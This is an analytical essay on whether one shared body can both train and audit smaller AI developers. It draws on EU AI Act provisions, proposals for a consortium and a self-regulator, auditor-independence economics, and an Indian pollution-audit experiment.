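# Shared bodies that both support and audit smaller AI developers

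## Smaller AI developers and the idea of a shared safety body

A shared safety body for AI is an organisation that many smaller developers share because none of them can afford a full safety department alone. It would train their staff, lend them testing tools and advise them on running a safety programme. In some versions of the idea, it would also examine the developers it has helped and report on them to customers, insurers or governments. It is still unclear whether the same body can both teach a developer and judge it. No such body in AI has a long record, so most of the evidence comes from older sectors such as banking and nuclear power.

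Ordinary usage blurs several of the terms in this debate. *Support* is anything that helps a developer do better safety work, including training, tools, templates, test facilities, computing power and advice. *Examination* is any check of a developer by somebody else, whether the result is confidential or public. An *audit* is an examination that compares the developer with stated criteria and reaches a conclusion for outsiders to rely on, as a bank relies on the audit of a company's accounts before it lends. *Independence* is freedom from interests and relationships that could bias the examiner's judgement or report. A referee whose daughter plays for one of the teams lacks independence, however fair-minded.

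An *apex body* is a central organisation that serves many small member organisations, which often own it. A wholesaler jointly owned by village grocers is an example. A *federation* is an apex body whose members stay legally separate and usually elect its board, just as local clubs elect the board of a national sports association.

A *combined body* is one organisation or federation that both supports and examines the same developers. It is like a driving school that can issue licences. The instructors would know each learner's habits far better than an outside examiner could, but they would also be grading their own teaching, a conflict that auditors call *self-review*.

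### Who the smaller developers are

A smaller AI developer is a company or lab that trains, adapts or releases AI models without the safety staff and budget of the few largest developers. Some are start-ups that train their own models, such as Cohere in Canada or Stability AI in Britain. Others adapt open models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, by training them further on their own data. A company that builds a legal assistant this way may employ nobody who has run a safety test, and the extra training can weaken safeguards that the original developer put in. University and non-profit labs also release models, sometimes on grants that cover little more than the training run. Legislators define "small" differently, so a developer can count as small under one law but not under another.

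These developers trail the largest labs, but their models may still need rigorous tests. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "frontier" systems, the most capable of their time, from "fringe" systems, which have fallen behind but remain powerful enough to need such tests. It argues that fringe systems need evaluation just as stringent as frontier systems do, but that evaluators need not search for unknown dangers, because they did that when the same level of ability was new. The paper describes it as plausible that fringe systems would greatly outnumber frontier ones, since they cost less to train, and leaves open how to classify a model fine-tuned from a frontier model.

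That forecast was made in 2023 and was not based on a count. One weakness in the argument is that defenders have some time to prepare before a smaller developer reproduces a dangerous capability. How much this helps depends on the danger. Software makers can patch a security hole within weeks, but a society has no comparable fix for a new pathogen. I think most readers would agree that the basic point still holds for any capability whose harm does not fade once it becomes familiar.

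A second reason is that a system can be high-risk because of what people use it for, whatever its raw capability. The EU's AI Act classifies systems this way, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives as examples software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or decides who gets credit. A ten-person company can build any of these, and its errors affect the same applicants and borrowers as a large company's would.

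### What smaller developers lack

The safety gap between AI companies is wide and, by some accounts, has grown. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, concluded in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) that a few motivated companies were adopting stronger controls while others neglected basic safeguards. The Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek received failing overall grades. A year later, its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the safety frameworks published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits, which suggests that money alone does not secure credible examination.

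Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) give more detailed scores in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments, which covered areas such as adversarial testing (red-teaming), the protection of model weights and public reporting. The researchers split the commitments into 30 indicators and scored each company one or zero on each, for a total of 480 scores. A company scored one only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

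| Group | Companies | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% | 15.6% |
| Signed September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% | 6.4% |
| Signed July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% | – |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% | 6.9% |
| All others | 10 | 40.7% | 11.4% |

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The individual scores do not suggest that size explains their lead over the September group. That group included IBM and Nvidia, which scored 53.3% and 50.0%, and Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, had the lowest score of all. OpenAI and Anthropic came first and second with far fewer employees than either Apple or IBM. Among the ten companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit for frontier safety, the four start-ups (Cohere, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI) average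 about 38%, close to the average of roughly 40% for the six publicly traded companies.

Other explanations fit at least as well. Companies that mainly build frontier models have more reason to study their dangers than companies that mostly sell chips or office software. Wang and colleagues point out that some commitments suited some signatories poorly. For example, a company that trains few models has few weights to protect. The July group also had two more months to publish documents, but both groups had over 15 months, and the researchers thought a better fit with existing business practice was the more likely cause. The scoring rule could also matter, because a developer that does careful work but never writes it up gets a zero, and writing it up takes staff.

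Forum membership separates the companies more sharply than anything else in the data. All six members signed in July 2023. Inflection, the only other July signatory, did not join the Forum and scored 36.7%, level with the weaker companies in the September group. The Forum has published technical reports intended partly to help companies meet such commitments, so a shared body may have raised its members' scores. But its founders were already among the companies most committed to safety work, and membership itself earned most of them a point for sharing information about risks. The data don't show how much each of these factors contributed to the scores.

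Both large and small companies scored poorly on security. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which does not match the individual scores.) Some of those companies may protect their weights well but keep the details private for good reason.

None of this covers the smallest developers, since no university lab or ten-person start-up signed. The nearest evidence on them comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative under which organisations voluntarily report how they manage AI risks. *G7 AI transparency reporting*, an OECD review of reports from 20 organisations, found that the larger technology firms had more advanced evaluation methods and paid more attention to risks to society as a whole. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* reported that smaller organisations concentrated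 on problems specific to their sector, which may be sensible for a team that makes one medical tool. The OECD (2025) also reported that watermarks and other technical means of marking AI-generated content remained rare beyond some large firms. Participants volunteered and described their own practices, so the real gap between large and small developers may well be wider.

Those participants wanted simpler forms, clearer guidance and separate tracks for different kinds of organisation. They strongly opposed any ranking of the reports because they thought it could penalise honesty and deter participation. This suggests that developers will share information with a body that helps them learn from one another, but will become warier if it also grades them. A combined body would have to do both. The OECD has since opened its scheme to more kinds of organisation in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.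 IT-Online reported that more than 50 companies had pledged to take part in the streamlined version, which the OECD expects to help small and medium-sized firms in particular.

There is little evidence on costs. In the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that amended the AI Act, EU legislators acknowledged that compliance had proved a heavier burden than expected. They blamed delays in technical standards and national arrangements for certification, and noted that the duty to train staff in AI weighed particularly on smaller enterprises. ACT, a trade association whose members stood to gain from lighter rules, had told policymakers that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies, according to its *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026). The EU estimates that the amendments will save businesses up to €433 million, according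 to *Φον Ντερ Λάιεν για συμφωνία «Digital Omnibus»*, from the Greek news site Reporter.gr. This economy-wide total doesn't show what one start-up pays to comply, let alone what a serious evaluation of one model costs, and any business plan for a shared body would need both figures.

### What a shared body could supply, and what exists already

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways AI labs could usefully work together. They include joint testing (labs attacking one another's models), disclosing incidents and near-misses, exchanging safety methods, and sharing computing power. The paper focuses on the largest labs and mentions smaller ones only under computing power, but most of the list also applies to smaller developers. The table pairs the main needs of a smaller developer with help it can already find.

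| Need | What a shared body could supply | What already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation tools | Test suites kept up to date, with staff to run them and interpret the results | Free software and guidance from public institutes |
| Red-team staff | Specialists who move from member to member and attack each model before release | Commercial evaluators and testing platforms |
| Computing power | Reserved time on a common cluster for safety tests | Public supercomputing schemes, such as the EU's AI Factories |
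| Incident alerts | A confidential channel for failures and near-misses | Sharing among Frontier Model Forum members |
| Training | Courses and placements for safety staff | Public training in AI literacy |
| Policy templates | Model safety policies that a small team can adapt | Simplified documentation forms under the EU AI Act |

Small developers already have useful free tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, publishes Inspect, an open-source software framework for evaluating AI models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology offers a general framework for managing AI risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues described it as a roadmap for building internal procedures, without specific provision for frontier risks. A small developer can download both in an afternoon, but it still needs someone who knows which tests suit its model and can tell whether a reassuring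 result comes from a badly designed test. Pooling ought to help most with this expertise, because a specialist needed by one start-up for three weeks a year could serve fifteen of them.

Antitrust law complicates pooling because smaller developers compete with one another, and the law restricts what competitors may arrange together. Felstead discusses four concerns: agreements to limit output, price fixing, the division of markets and the exchange of commercially sensitive information. A joint promise to delay risky releases could look like an agreement to limit output, and a shared incident file could contain commercially sensitive information. US regulators' guidelines on collaboration between competitors stopped being official policy in 2024. Felstead suspects that legal uncertainty deters labs even from lawful collaboration.

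The EU has gone furthest in building support for small firms into an AI law. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It extended several kinds of help from small and medium-sized enterprises to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the usual definition of a small firm without becoming large. As the law firm Orrick explains in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), both groups get four things:

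- simplified templates for technical documentation, which the private bodies that certify high-risk systems must accept;
- more proportionate expectations of their quality management;
- priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where developers test systems under an authority's supervision;
- caps on penalties.

The European Commission also runs a service desk and an information platform for questions about the Act, and a voluntary pact for companies that want to comply early. Under the amended law, the Commission and national governments should support companies' efforts to teach their staff about AI, for instance through training and exchanges of good practice. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought the EU had mainly given itself more time. The more practical limit for smaller developers is that nearly all this help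 concerns compliance with the Act. A template speeds up the paperwork on a risk test, for example, but the developer still has to run the test.

The EU's AI Act also combines support with examination. Article 70, in the consolidated text of Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires every member state to designate a market surveillance authority, which polices AI systems on sale. Under paragraph 8, the same national authorities may give guidance and advice on the Act, particularly to small firms and small mid-caps. The article requires them to act independently, impartially and without bias, but it does not bar an official who advised a company from taking part in a later decision to punish it. The Act is much stricter about the scientific panel that assists the Commission's AI Office, whose experts must be independent of every AI provider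 and publish a declaration of interests.

Sandboxes bring support and auditing even closer together. The authority and the company agree on what the company will test, how and for how long. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, describe the process as mentorship, in which officials help the company find risks, clarify what the law expects and produce documents that speed up its later assessment. The same officials can suspend or end the tests if serious problems appear. A company that keeps to the plan faces no fines, which gives it a reason to be candid. Spain has already opened a sandbox. National authorities now have until 2 August 2027 to set up at least one, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and the AI Office may add one at EU level. Sandboxes have so few places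 that they probably won't reach most smaller developers.

### Earlier proposals for a shared body

The fullest early design is the international consortium of developers and outside evaluators that Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed in 2023. It would coordinate evaluations, set standards quickly and advise regulators on matters including which evaluators are competent. A developer would apply to the consortium before training an advanced model. The consortium would class the planned model as frontier or fringe, mainly by the computing power needed to train it, and then assign the evaluators. Developers would not choose their own because the researchers feared that evaluators would then compete to be lenient. Each evaluator would be accredited for particular kinds of risk, charge a price set by the consortium, and recommend whether to approve or reject the model.

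The paper also considers keeping evaluators anonymous, so that they would not fear losing future work over a harsh report, but doubts that this could work in a field where everyone knows everyone. Developers and evaluators could both join the consortium, which creates a conflict of interest, and the paper leaves open whether they should have equal rights. One option is to admit members with a conflict of interest but give them no say in decisions or standards. The paper also leaves open how to fund the consortium. Fees from developers would make it depend on the companies it oversees, while government subsidies would expose it to threats of cuts. The paper somewhat favours the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory, where each member state pays according to its national income and has one vote. Larger contributors to CERN have occasionally sought influence to match their payments,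 mostly without success.

The proposal cites the International Civil Aviation Organization as a precedent. Its auditors examine the aviation systems of its member countries, which shows that an organisation can audit its own members. But smaller AI developers would get little support from the consortium. Accreditation would let the best evaluators work entirely on frontier systems, while commercial platforms, and perhaps automated tests, handled the rest. Smaller developers might get cheaper examinations as methods matured, but the design doesn't make anyone responsible for teaching them.

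Other proposals begin with research instead of tests. In a typical proposal, a neutral non-profit collects safety findings from its members, sorts them by sensitivity and passes them on. The largest labs contribute the most and see the most, while smaller companies contribute less and get access to a middle tier. Such a body supports smaller developers but doesn't audit them, and a drawback is that the developers most in need of the findings have the least to offer in exchange. The closest existing body is the Frontier Model Forum. According to Felstead, its members have a voluntary arrangement for sharing information and a fund for independent safety research, but in 2025 the members were six of the largest developers.

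Broad membership does not guarantee much exchange of information either. All 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a forum that a government agency had set up, and all got credit for belonging to a forum. The researchers found grounds to credit only seven with belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, in most cases because the company was a member of the Frontier Model Forum.

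*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a body with much stronger enforcement powers, modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. FINRA writes binding rules for more than 3,000 firms, inspects them, and can fine them or bar them from the business. Industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve FINRA's rules and can hear appeals against its decisions. A majority of FINRA's directors must come from outside the industry.

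Thomas proposes that Congress create a similar agency for AI, recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the self-regulatory organisation beneath it, and require the largest developers to join. Each member would hold a board seat alongside independent directors. Staff on loan from the labs could help write the audit rules, and the organisation could conduct audits itself or set requirements for outside auditors. Because every competitor would face the same rules, no lab would fall behind by spending more on safety.

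An industry that pays for its examiner and sits on its board may make the examiner less strict. Thomas concedes that financial self-regulators have had scandals, including one in 1994 that led the Securities and Exchange Commission to demand more diverse boards, but argues that direct regulation and current lobbying are also open to capture. An AI self-regulator would have perhaps a dozen members, each with great political influence, so Thomas calls for strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to step in.

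This design largely excludes smaller developers. The membership thresholds, based on computing power, revenue or research spending, are meant to cover frontier labs and exempt newcomers. Thomas argues that the cost of compliance would not entrench incumbents, since frontier models already cost billions to build. That reasoning does not hold for a start-up with thirty employees, so extending the scheme to smaller developers would mean adding the training, tools and shared staff it now lacks.

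The research hub offers support, the self-regulatory organisation offers examination, and the 2023 consortium offers examination with some shared standards and knowledge. None of these proposals would both teach a smaller developer and audit it. Federations of small cooperative banks have long done both for their members.

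## Theory: what is gained and lost when one body does both

Accountants have argued for decades over whether an auditor should also sell advice to the companies it audits. Economists joined the debate around 1980, and most of their reasoning also applies to a body that teaches a small AI developer and later audits it. Someone who has helped a developer knows where to look for problems but may have reasons to overlook them. The developer may also have reasons to stop confiding in that person.

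### What a combined body gains

Supporting a developer and examining its system require much of the same information. In *The Provision of Non-Audit Services by Auditors*, a defence of accounting firms that sell advice, Arruñada (1999) points out that an auditor who evaluates a company's internal controls learns nearly everything needed to improve them. Similarly, before AI evaluators can test a start-up's medical chatbot, they have to learn which open model the start-up adapted, what data went into the extra training and which filters surround the model. A support team that helped to install the filters already knows this. If learning the system takes two weeks of a three-week examination, a combined body could save up to two thirds of the work. Small developers would benefit most, because a complicated system takes just as long to understand when its owner has little revenue.

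Prior knowledge can also improve the examination. A trainer may remember that the start-up tested its chatbot's refusals only in English, so the examiner can try other languages first. Arruñada argues that auditors learn things from advisory work that rarely appear in the accounts, such as how capable the managers are. Similarly, no document shows whether a developer's engineers take incident reports seriously, but someone who has worked beside them for a month will have a fair idea.

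What examiners learn can also improve support. If they find that nine of twenty members never retest a model after further training, the next course can cover retesting and the toolkit can include an automatic reminder. Separate bodies could do this too if the examiners published their common findings, but the process would probably be slower, and the examiners would have to leave out details that could identify a developer.

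A shared body can employ scarce experts more easily if they both support and audit developers. Small developers might need a specialist in biological misuse for only six weeks of examinations a year, and the specialist could spend the rest of the year teaching courses and giving advice. Arruñada makes the same argument about industry experts in accounting firms, but concedes that savings on any one client were shrinking in the largest firms, where different teams did the two jobs. A shared AI body could also lose these savings if it grew and split the work between teams.

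Advising can also draw the best staff away from auditing, especially if it is more pleasant work. In *How Is the Audit Market Affected by Characteristics of the Nonaudit Services*, Friedman and Mahieux argue that competing in two markets changes an accounting firm's incentive to invest in audit quality, apart from any effect of shared knowledge or lost independence.

The last gain is early warning. A developer that finds its model leaking customer data may call the person who trained its staff long before it reports the problem officially, and an early call leaves time to fix it before release. Whether the developer calls depends on what it expects the trainer to do with the information.

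### Five threats to the examiner's judgement

The standard list of conflicts comes from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). Its *Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025) sorts threats to an accountant's judgement into five kinds. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Threat | What can bias the examiner | Example in a shared AI body |
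|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Money or another personal stake | A developer that pays a fifth of the body's fees is about to fail its audit |
| Self-review | Earlier work by the examiner or a colleague | An examiner must decide whether a colleague's jailbreak test was good enough |
| Advocacy | Having promoted the client's position | The body has told legislators that its members need only light rules, then finds a dangerous flaw in one member's model |
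| Familiarity | A long or close relationship | An engineer who has coached a start-up for three years accepts its promise to fix a fault later |
| Intimidation | Pressure, real or perceived | A founder on the body's board hints that a harsh examiner will lose her job |

Some kinds of support create far more self-review than others. Before an accounting firm sells a service to an audit client, the code requires it to consider whether the results will affect the accounts or the financial controls behind them, and whether its auditors will evaluate or rely on that work. The equivalent test for AI would be whether the support becomes part of what the examiner judges. A general course on red-teaming or time on a shared computing cluster mostly doesn't. But if the body writes a developer's safety policy, its examiners will later have to judge their colleagues' work.

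An examiner's familiarity with a developer is harder to separate from the benefits, because working closely with the developer teaches the examiner about the system but also makes the examiner sympathetic. Advocacy is easier to avoid, since a body can train and examine its members without lobbying for them, although members who pay for a federation often expect it to speak on their behalf.

The code requires auditors to be independent both in mind and in appearance. Independence of mind means that nothing compromises the auditor's judgement. An auditor lacks independence in appearance if a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the circumstances had compromised the auditor's integrity or objectivity. Even an honest auditor can therefore fail the standard, because outsiders can't observe honesty and have to judge by the circumstances.

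### Dependence on fees

The best-known argument about fees comes from DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, summarise the steps. The first audit of a new client costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn the client's business. Auditors competing for the client bid below their first-year cost, a practice called low-balling, and expect to recover the loss from later fees. They recover it only if the client stays, so a client that threatens to leave gains power over its auditor.

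Suppose a developer needs two yearly audits. Each would cost a new evaluator $100,000 to carry out, but an evaluator that has done the first can do the second for $70,000. No rival can do the second for less than $100,000, so the first evaluator can charge almost that much and make nearly $30,000. Evaluators competing for the first audit foresee this profit and lower their bids to about $70,000. The winner then roughly breaks even if the developer stays for both years, but loses about $30,000 if the developer leaves after one. A developer unhappy with a draft report can therefore press for changes by threatening to leave.

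Banning the discount would not remove the pressure. The evaluator would charge $100,000 in the first year but still have $30,000 of second-year profit to lose. Arruñada compares low first fees to the phones that mobile companies give away, expecting to earn the money back from later bills. A customer who paid full price for the phone would be just as tied to the company.

DeAngelo argues that a large auditor has more reason to resist pressure from a client, because if it is caught cheating for one, it may lose future fees from the others. Suppose an evaluator has twenty clients, each worth $30,000 in future profit. If it reports a serious flaw, it loses one client and keeps $570,000. If it hides the flaw, it keeps the full $600,000 unless someone finds out, in which case it loses everything. Hiding the flaw pays only if the chance of discovery is below 5%. For an evaluator with two such clients,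 the threshold is 50%.

If all twenty clients buy advice as well, the threshold stays at 5%, because the profit from each client and the amount the evaluator would lose in a scandal rise in proportion. If only the flawed developer buys advice, and this raises that developer's value to the evaluator to $70,000, the threshold rises to about 11%. Arruñada therefore considers the spread of income across clients crucial. He would require auditors to publish how concentrated their income is and leave most of the rest to the market.

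Simunic and Stein object that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall with experience of a client in the way the argument requires. *A Multiperiod Model and Experimental Evidence of Independence* partly avoids this problem. In its model, low first fees and impaired independence arise without any outside cost of switching auditors, because the current auditor and client know things about future audits that outsiders do not. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) supports DeAngelo's view of reputation. It found that, among companies in possible financial distress, auditors were more likely to issue warnings about the larger ones, even though they had most reason to protect the fees from those clients.

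Reputation may protect AI audits less well than financial audits. It deters an evaluator from being lenient only if someone is likely to discover the leniency and other clients would then leave. When a company collapses soon after a clean audit, investors and lawyers re-examine the auditor's work. A flawed AI model can do harm that nobody traces to the model, let alone to its evaluator. Even after a scandal, other developers may stay with the evaluator if their customers never cared about its certificates.

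A federation with 200 members doesn't depend on any one of them, which should help its examiners resist pressure from a single member. But the members elect the board together, and they may all prefer lenient examinations. That preference should weaken if customers or insurers reward a certificate that is hard to get, because each member then has a reason to want strict examinations, at least for the others.

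### Why developers may stop talking

The code's five threats all concern the examiner, but the developer can also undermine an examination by withholding information. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) analyses this problem in company boards, which advise chief executives but can also overrule them. A chief executive who shares more information gets better advice but also makes it easier for the board to intervene. Because the chief executive values control, this is a reason to share less.

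In simplified notation, the chief executive discloses information when G ≥ D(b − v), where G is the gain from better advice and D is how much disclosure raises the chance that the board takes over the decision. If the board takes over, the chief executive loses b but gains v because an informed board decides better.

Suppose a developer discovers that its model can write convincing phishing emails. In this example, with invented figures, good advice is worth $10,000 to the developer, a forced launch delay would cost it $50,000, and a well-informed intervention would save it $10,000. The developer will talk if doing so raises the chance of a forced delay by no more than 25 percentage points. Talking to an adviser who has no power and must keep the information confidential doesn't raise that chance at all, so the developer tells the adviser everything. Talking to an examiner who must report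 serious flaws might raise it by 80 points, so the developer stays silent.

People have more reason to withhold information from a stricter examiner, because it will act more forcefully on what it learns. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive shares information with the board only if the board's independence does not exceed a certain level. Shareholders can therefore do better with a friendlier board, which learns more even though it monitors less.

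Once developers learn that a helper's notes may end up in an audit report, they have a reason to hide the problems that most need attention. This undermines the gain from early warning. It also weakens both the audits and the support, since a trainer cannot fix a fault that nobody mentions.

Adams and Ferreira also consider two separate boards, one that advises and one that monitors, that share no information. The chief executive then tells the advisers everything but, if control matters enough to him or her, tells the monitors nothing, so they do their job less well. A firewall inside a combined AI body, meaning rules that separate the staff, pay and files of the support and audit sides, would likewise protect candour but give up much of the shared knowledge that was supposed to make examination cheaper and more effective.

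A single board still works better when chief executives don't mind losing control very much, because what they disclose then improves both the advice and the monitoring. This suggests that whether a combined body works better for AI developers depends on what happens to a developer that admits a problem. A developer will probably tell the body about a gap in its documentation if it only has to fix the gap within a month, but it is much less likely to volunteer a flaw that could stop a release.

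Staying silent is easier in the model than it would be in practice, where an examiner may have the right to read logs and interview staff, and a regulator could punish concealment. In *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, a large survey, directors who saw themselves mainly as monitors reported taking less part in boardroom discussion than directors whose chief executives often asked them for advice. This is some evidence for the theory, but the directors were describing themselves, and those who say little in meetings may come to think of themselves as monitors.

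### A model with invented numbers

DeAngelo also proposed a definition of audit quality: the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor both discovers a breach and reports it. According to Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, it is one of the two most cited definitions. It is useful here because a combined body may be better at discovering flaws and worse at reporting them. Adding the effect of support gives a simple formula for the share of developers left with a serious flaw that nobody has reported:

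p(1 − s)(1 − dr)

Here p is the share of developers that start with a serious flaw, and s is the share of those flaws that support work fixes. d is the chance that the examiner finds a remaining flaw, and r is the chance that the examiner then reports it. The table applies the formula to 10,000 developers, with p = 0.30 in both cases. All the inputs are invented.

| Outcome | Separate bodies (s = 0.20, d = 0.60, r = 0.95) | Combined body (s = 0.40, d = 0.75, r = 0.70) |
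|---|---|---|
| Developers that start with a serious flaw | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Support repairs the flaw | 600 | 1,200 |
| Examiner finds and reports it | 1,368 | 945 |
| Examiner finds it but doesn't report it | 72 | 405 |
| Examiner misses it | 960 | 450 |
| Serious flaw remains unreported | 1,032 (10.3%) | 855 (8.6%) |

The combined body does better overall, but only because its support is better. Its examiners find and report 52.5% of the remaining flaws, compared with 57% for the separate examiners. If its support were no better than that of the separate bodies, it would leave 11.4% of developers with an unreported flaw. Even with the better support, it loses its advantage if r falls below about 0.57.

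Whether to combine the two roles therefore depends on why the combined body gives better support. A separate support body that also repaired 40% of flaws, alongside the strict separate examiner, would leave only 7.7%. If the combined body repairs more because its trainers learn from its examiners, separation might destroy that benefit. If it repairs more because it has a bigger budget, a funder could get a better result by spending the same money on two separate bodies.

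The model holds s, d and r fixed, but developers would respond to the design. Suppose the combined body becomes as strict as the separate examiner, raising r to 0.95, and its members confide less, cutting s to 0.25 and d to 0.60. The body would then leave 9.7% of developers with an unreported flaw, more than when it concealed almost a third of what it found. Nobody has measured how strongly AI developers would react, and a smaller drop in candour would reverse the result.

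The example also leaves out false alarms. After support, 8,200 of the combined body's developers have no serious flaw. If its examiners wrongly failed 5% of these, they would damage the reputations of 410 sound developers, and a small company might not survive that. Examiners who already know the systems would probably make fewer such mistakes, which favours combining the two roles.

The formula also gives the same weight to a flaw that the examiner missed and one that the examiner kept quiet about, though the public would not. The combined body knows of 405 of its 855 unreported flaws, while the separate examiner knows of 72 of its 1,032. If a journalist discovered the concealment, customers might stop trusting any of the body's certificates. Careful developers would then lose a way to prove that they were careful.

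### Examination for improvement and audits for outsiders

The harm from a conflict of interest depends heavily on who will use the result. Some examinations are meant to help the developer improve, and only the developer sees the findings, whereas audits are for outsiders. The accountants' code defines an assurance engagement, the wider category that includes audits, as one that aims to give more confidence to users other than the party responsible for the subject matter.

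Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, similarly distinguish audits by a developer's own staff from audits by outsiders. Internal audits help developers improve their systems and check their compliance, but outsiders do not regard them as credible or independent, partly because outsiders rarely see the results. A confidential review by a shared body falls somewhere between the two, because the reviewer comes from outside the company but the findings stay within it.

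In a confidential review, the examiner has little reason to hide a flaw, because the developer is the only reader and usually wants to know about it. The main remaining danger is self-review, since a trainer may not notice, or may not want to admit, that the test he designed was poor. Even then, the developer has the model and the data and can check the work or ask someone else to.

A hospital that receives a clean audit of an AI triage system sees the conclusion and perhaps a summary, so it cannot tell whether the examiner found no serious flaw or found one and left it out. A misleading audit can be worse than none, because the hospital might otherwise have run its own trial. If fifty hospitals rely on the same report, one examiner's reluctance to upset a client affects patients in all of them.

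IESBA's rules for audits of financial statements reflect this difference. If the client is a "public interest entity", a category that includes listed companies and banks, the firm may not provide the service, because under the code no safeguard can reduce the self-review threat enough. For other clients, it may be enough to use different staff for the two jobs or have an uninvolved expert review the work. Even for a public interest entity, auditors may make recommendations about matters that arise during the audit, as long as they don't take over management's decisions. Under similar rules, an AI auditor could explain why a model failed and suggest changes, but could not make the changes itself and then certify the result.

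In assurance work other than financial audits and reviews, the code relaxes some rules, such as those on investments and family ties, when a report is only for a restricted group of users who understand its limits and explicitly agree to the looser terms. The rules on selling advice still apply, even with those users' consent.

A shared AI body can therefore combine its two roles more easily in confidential reviews, provided that they stay confidential. A start-up with a favourable review has a strong incentive to show it to customers and investors, who may mistake it for an audit. To prevent this, the body would have to restrict by contract how its reports are used and be willing to enforce the restriction against its own members.

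## Controlled experiments on auditors and advisers

The model above uses an invented number for how often examiners report the flaws they find. Economists have measured a similar rate among pollution auditors in India and tested whether choosing and paying those auditors differently makes them more honest.

### The Gujarat audit trial

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chooses and pays a certified private firm to do it. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the wastewater and chimney gases, recommend improvements, and send their report to the plant and the regulator.

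Many auditors were probably not taking all the samples, since plants in the usual system paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a full set of samples and laboratory tests at a textile plant cost about $800. The rules looked strict, in that no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

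| Feature | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random, by the researchers |
| Payment | From the plant, at a price the two agree | From a central pool, at a flat $900 |
| Back-checks | None | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, between $700 and $1,050 per audit |

In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

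Near the end of that year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the usual system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks showed that 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in that band.

Across all pollutants in the usual system, about 44% of readings were over the limit in the back-checks, compared with about 16% in the auditors' reports. In the new system, the figures were about 38% and 33%. Auditors therefore reported roughly 35% of violations under the usual system and 86% under the new one. These shares are closer to the earlier model's dr than to r alone, because an auditor who never took a sample had found nothing to report. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

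Better auditors joining the new system can't explain much of this improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once, and these firms reported far more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. When the researchers compared these firms' readings with back-checks, they found an improvement of similar size, but it was less certain because the sample was smaller.

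About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by more than ten times, but in under 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than half. Honest audits might have changed very little if the regulator had been unwilling to act.

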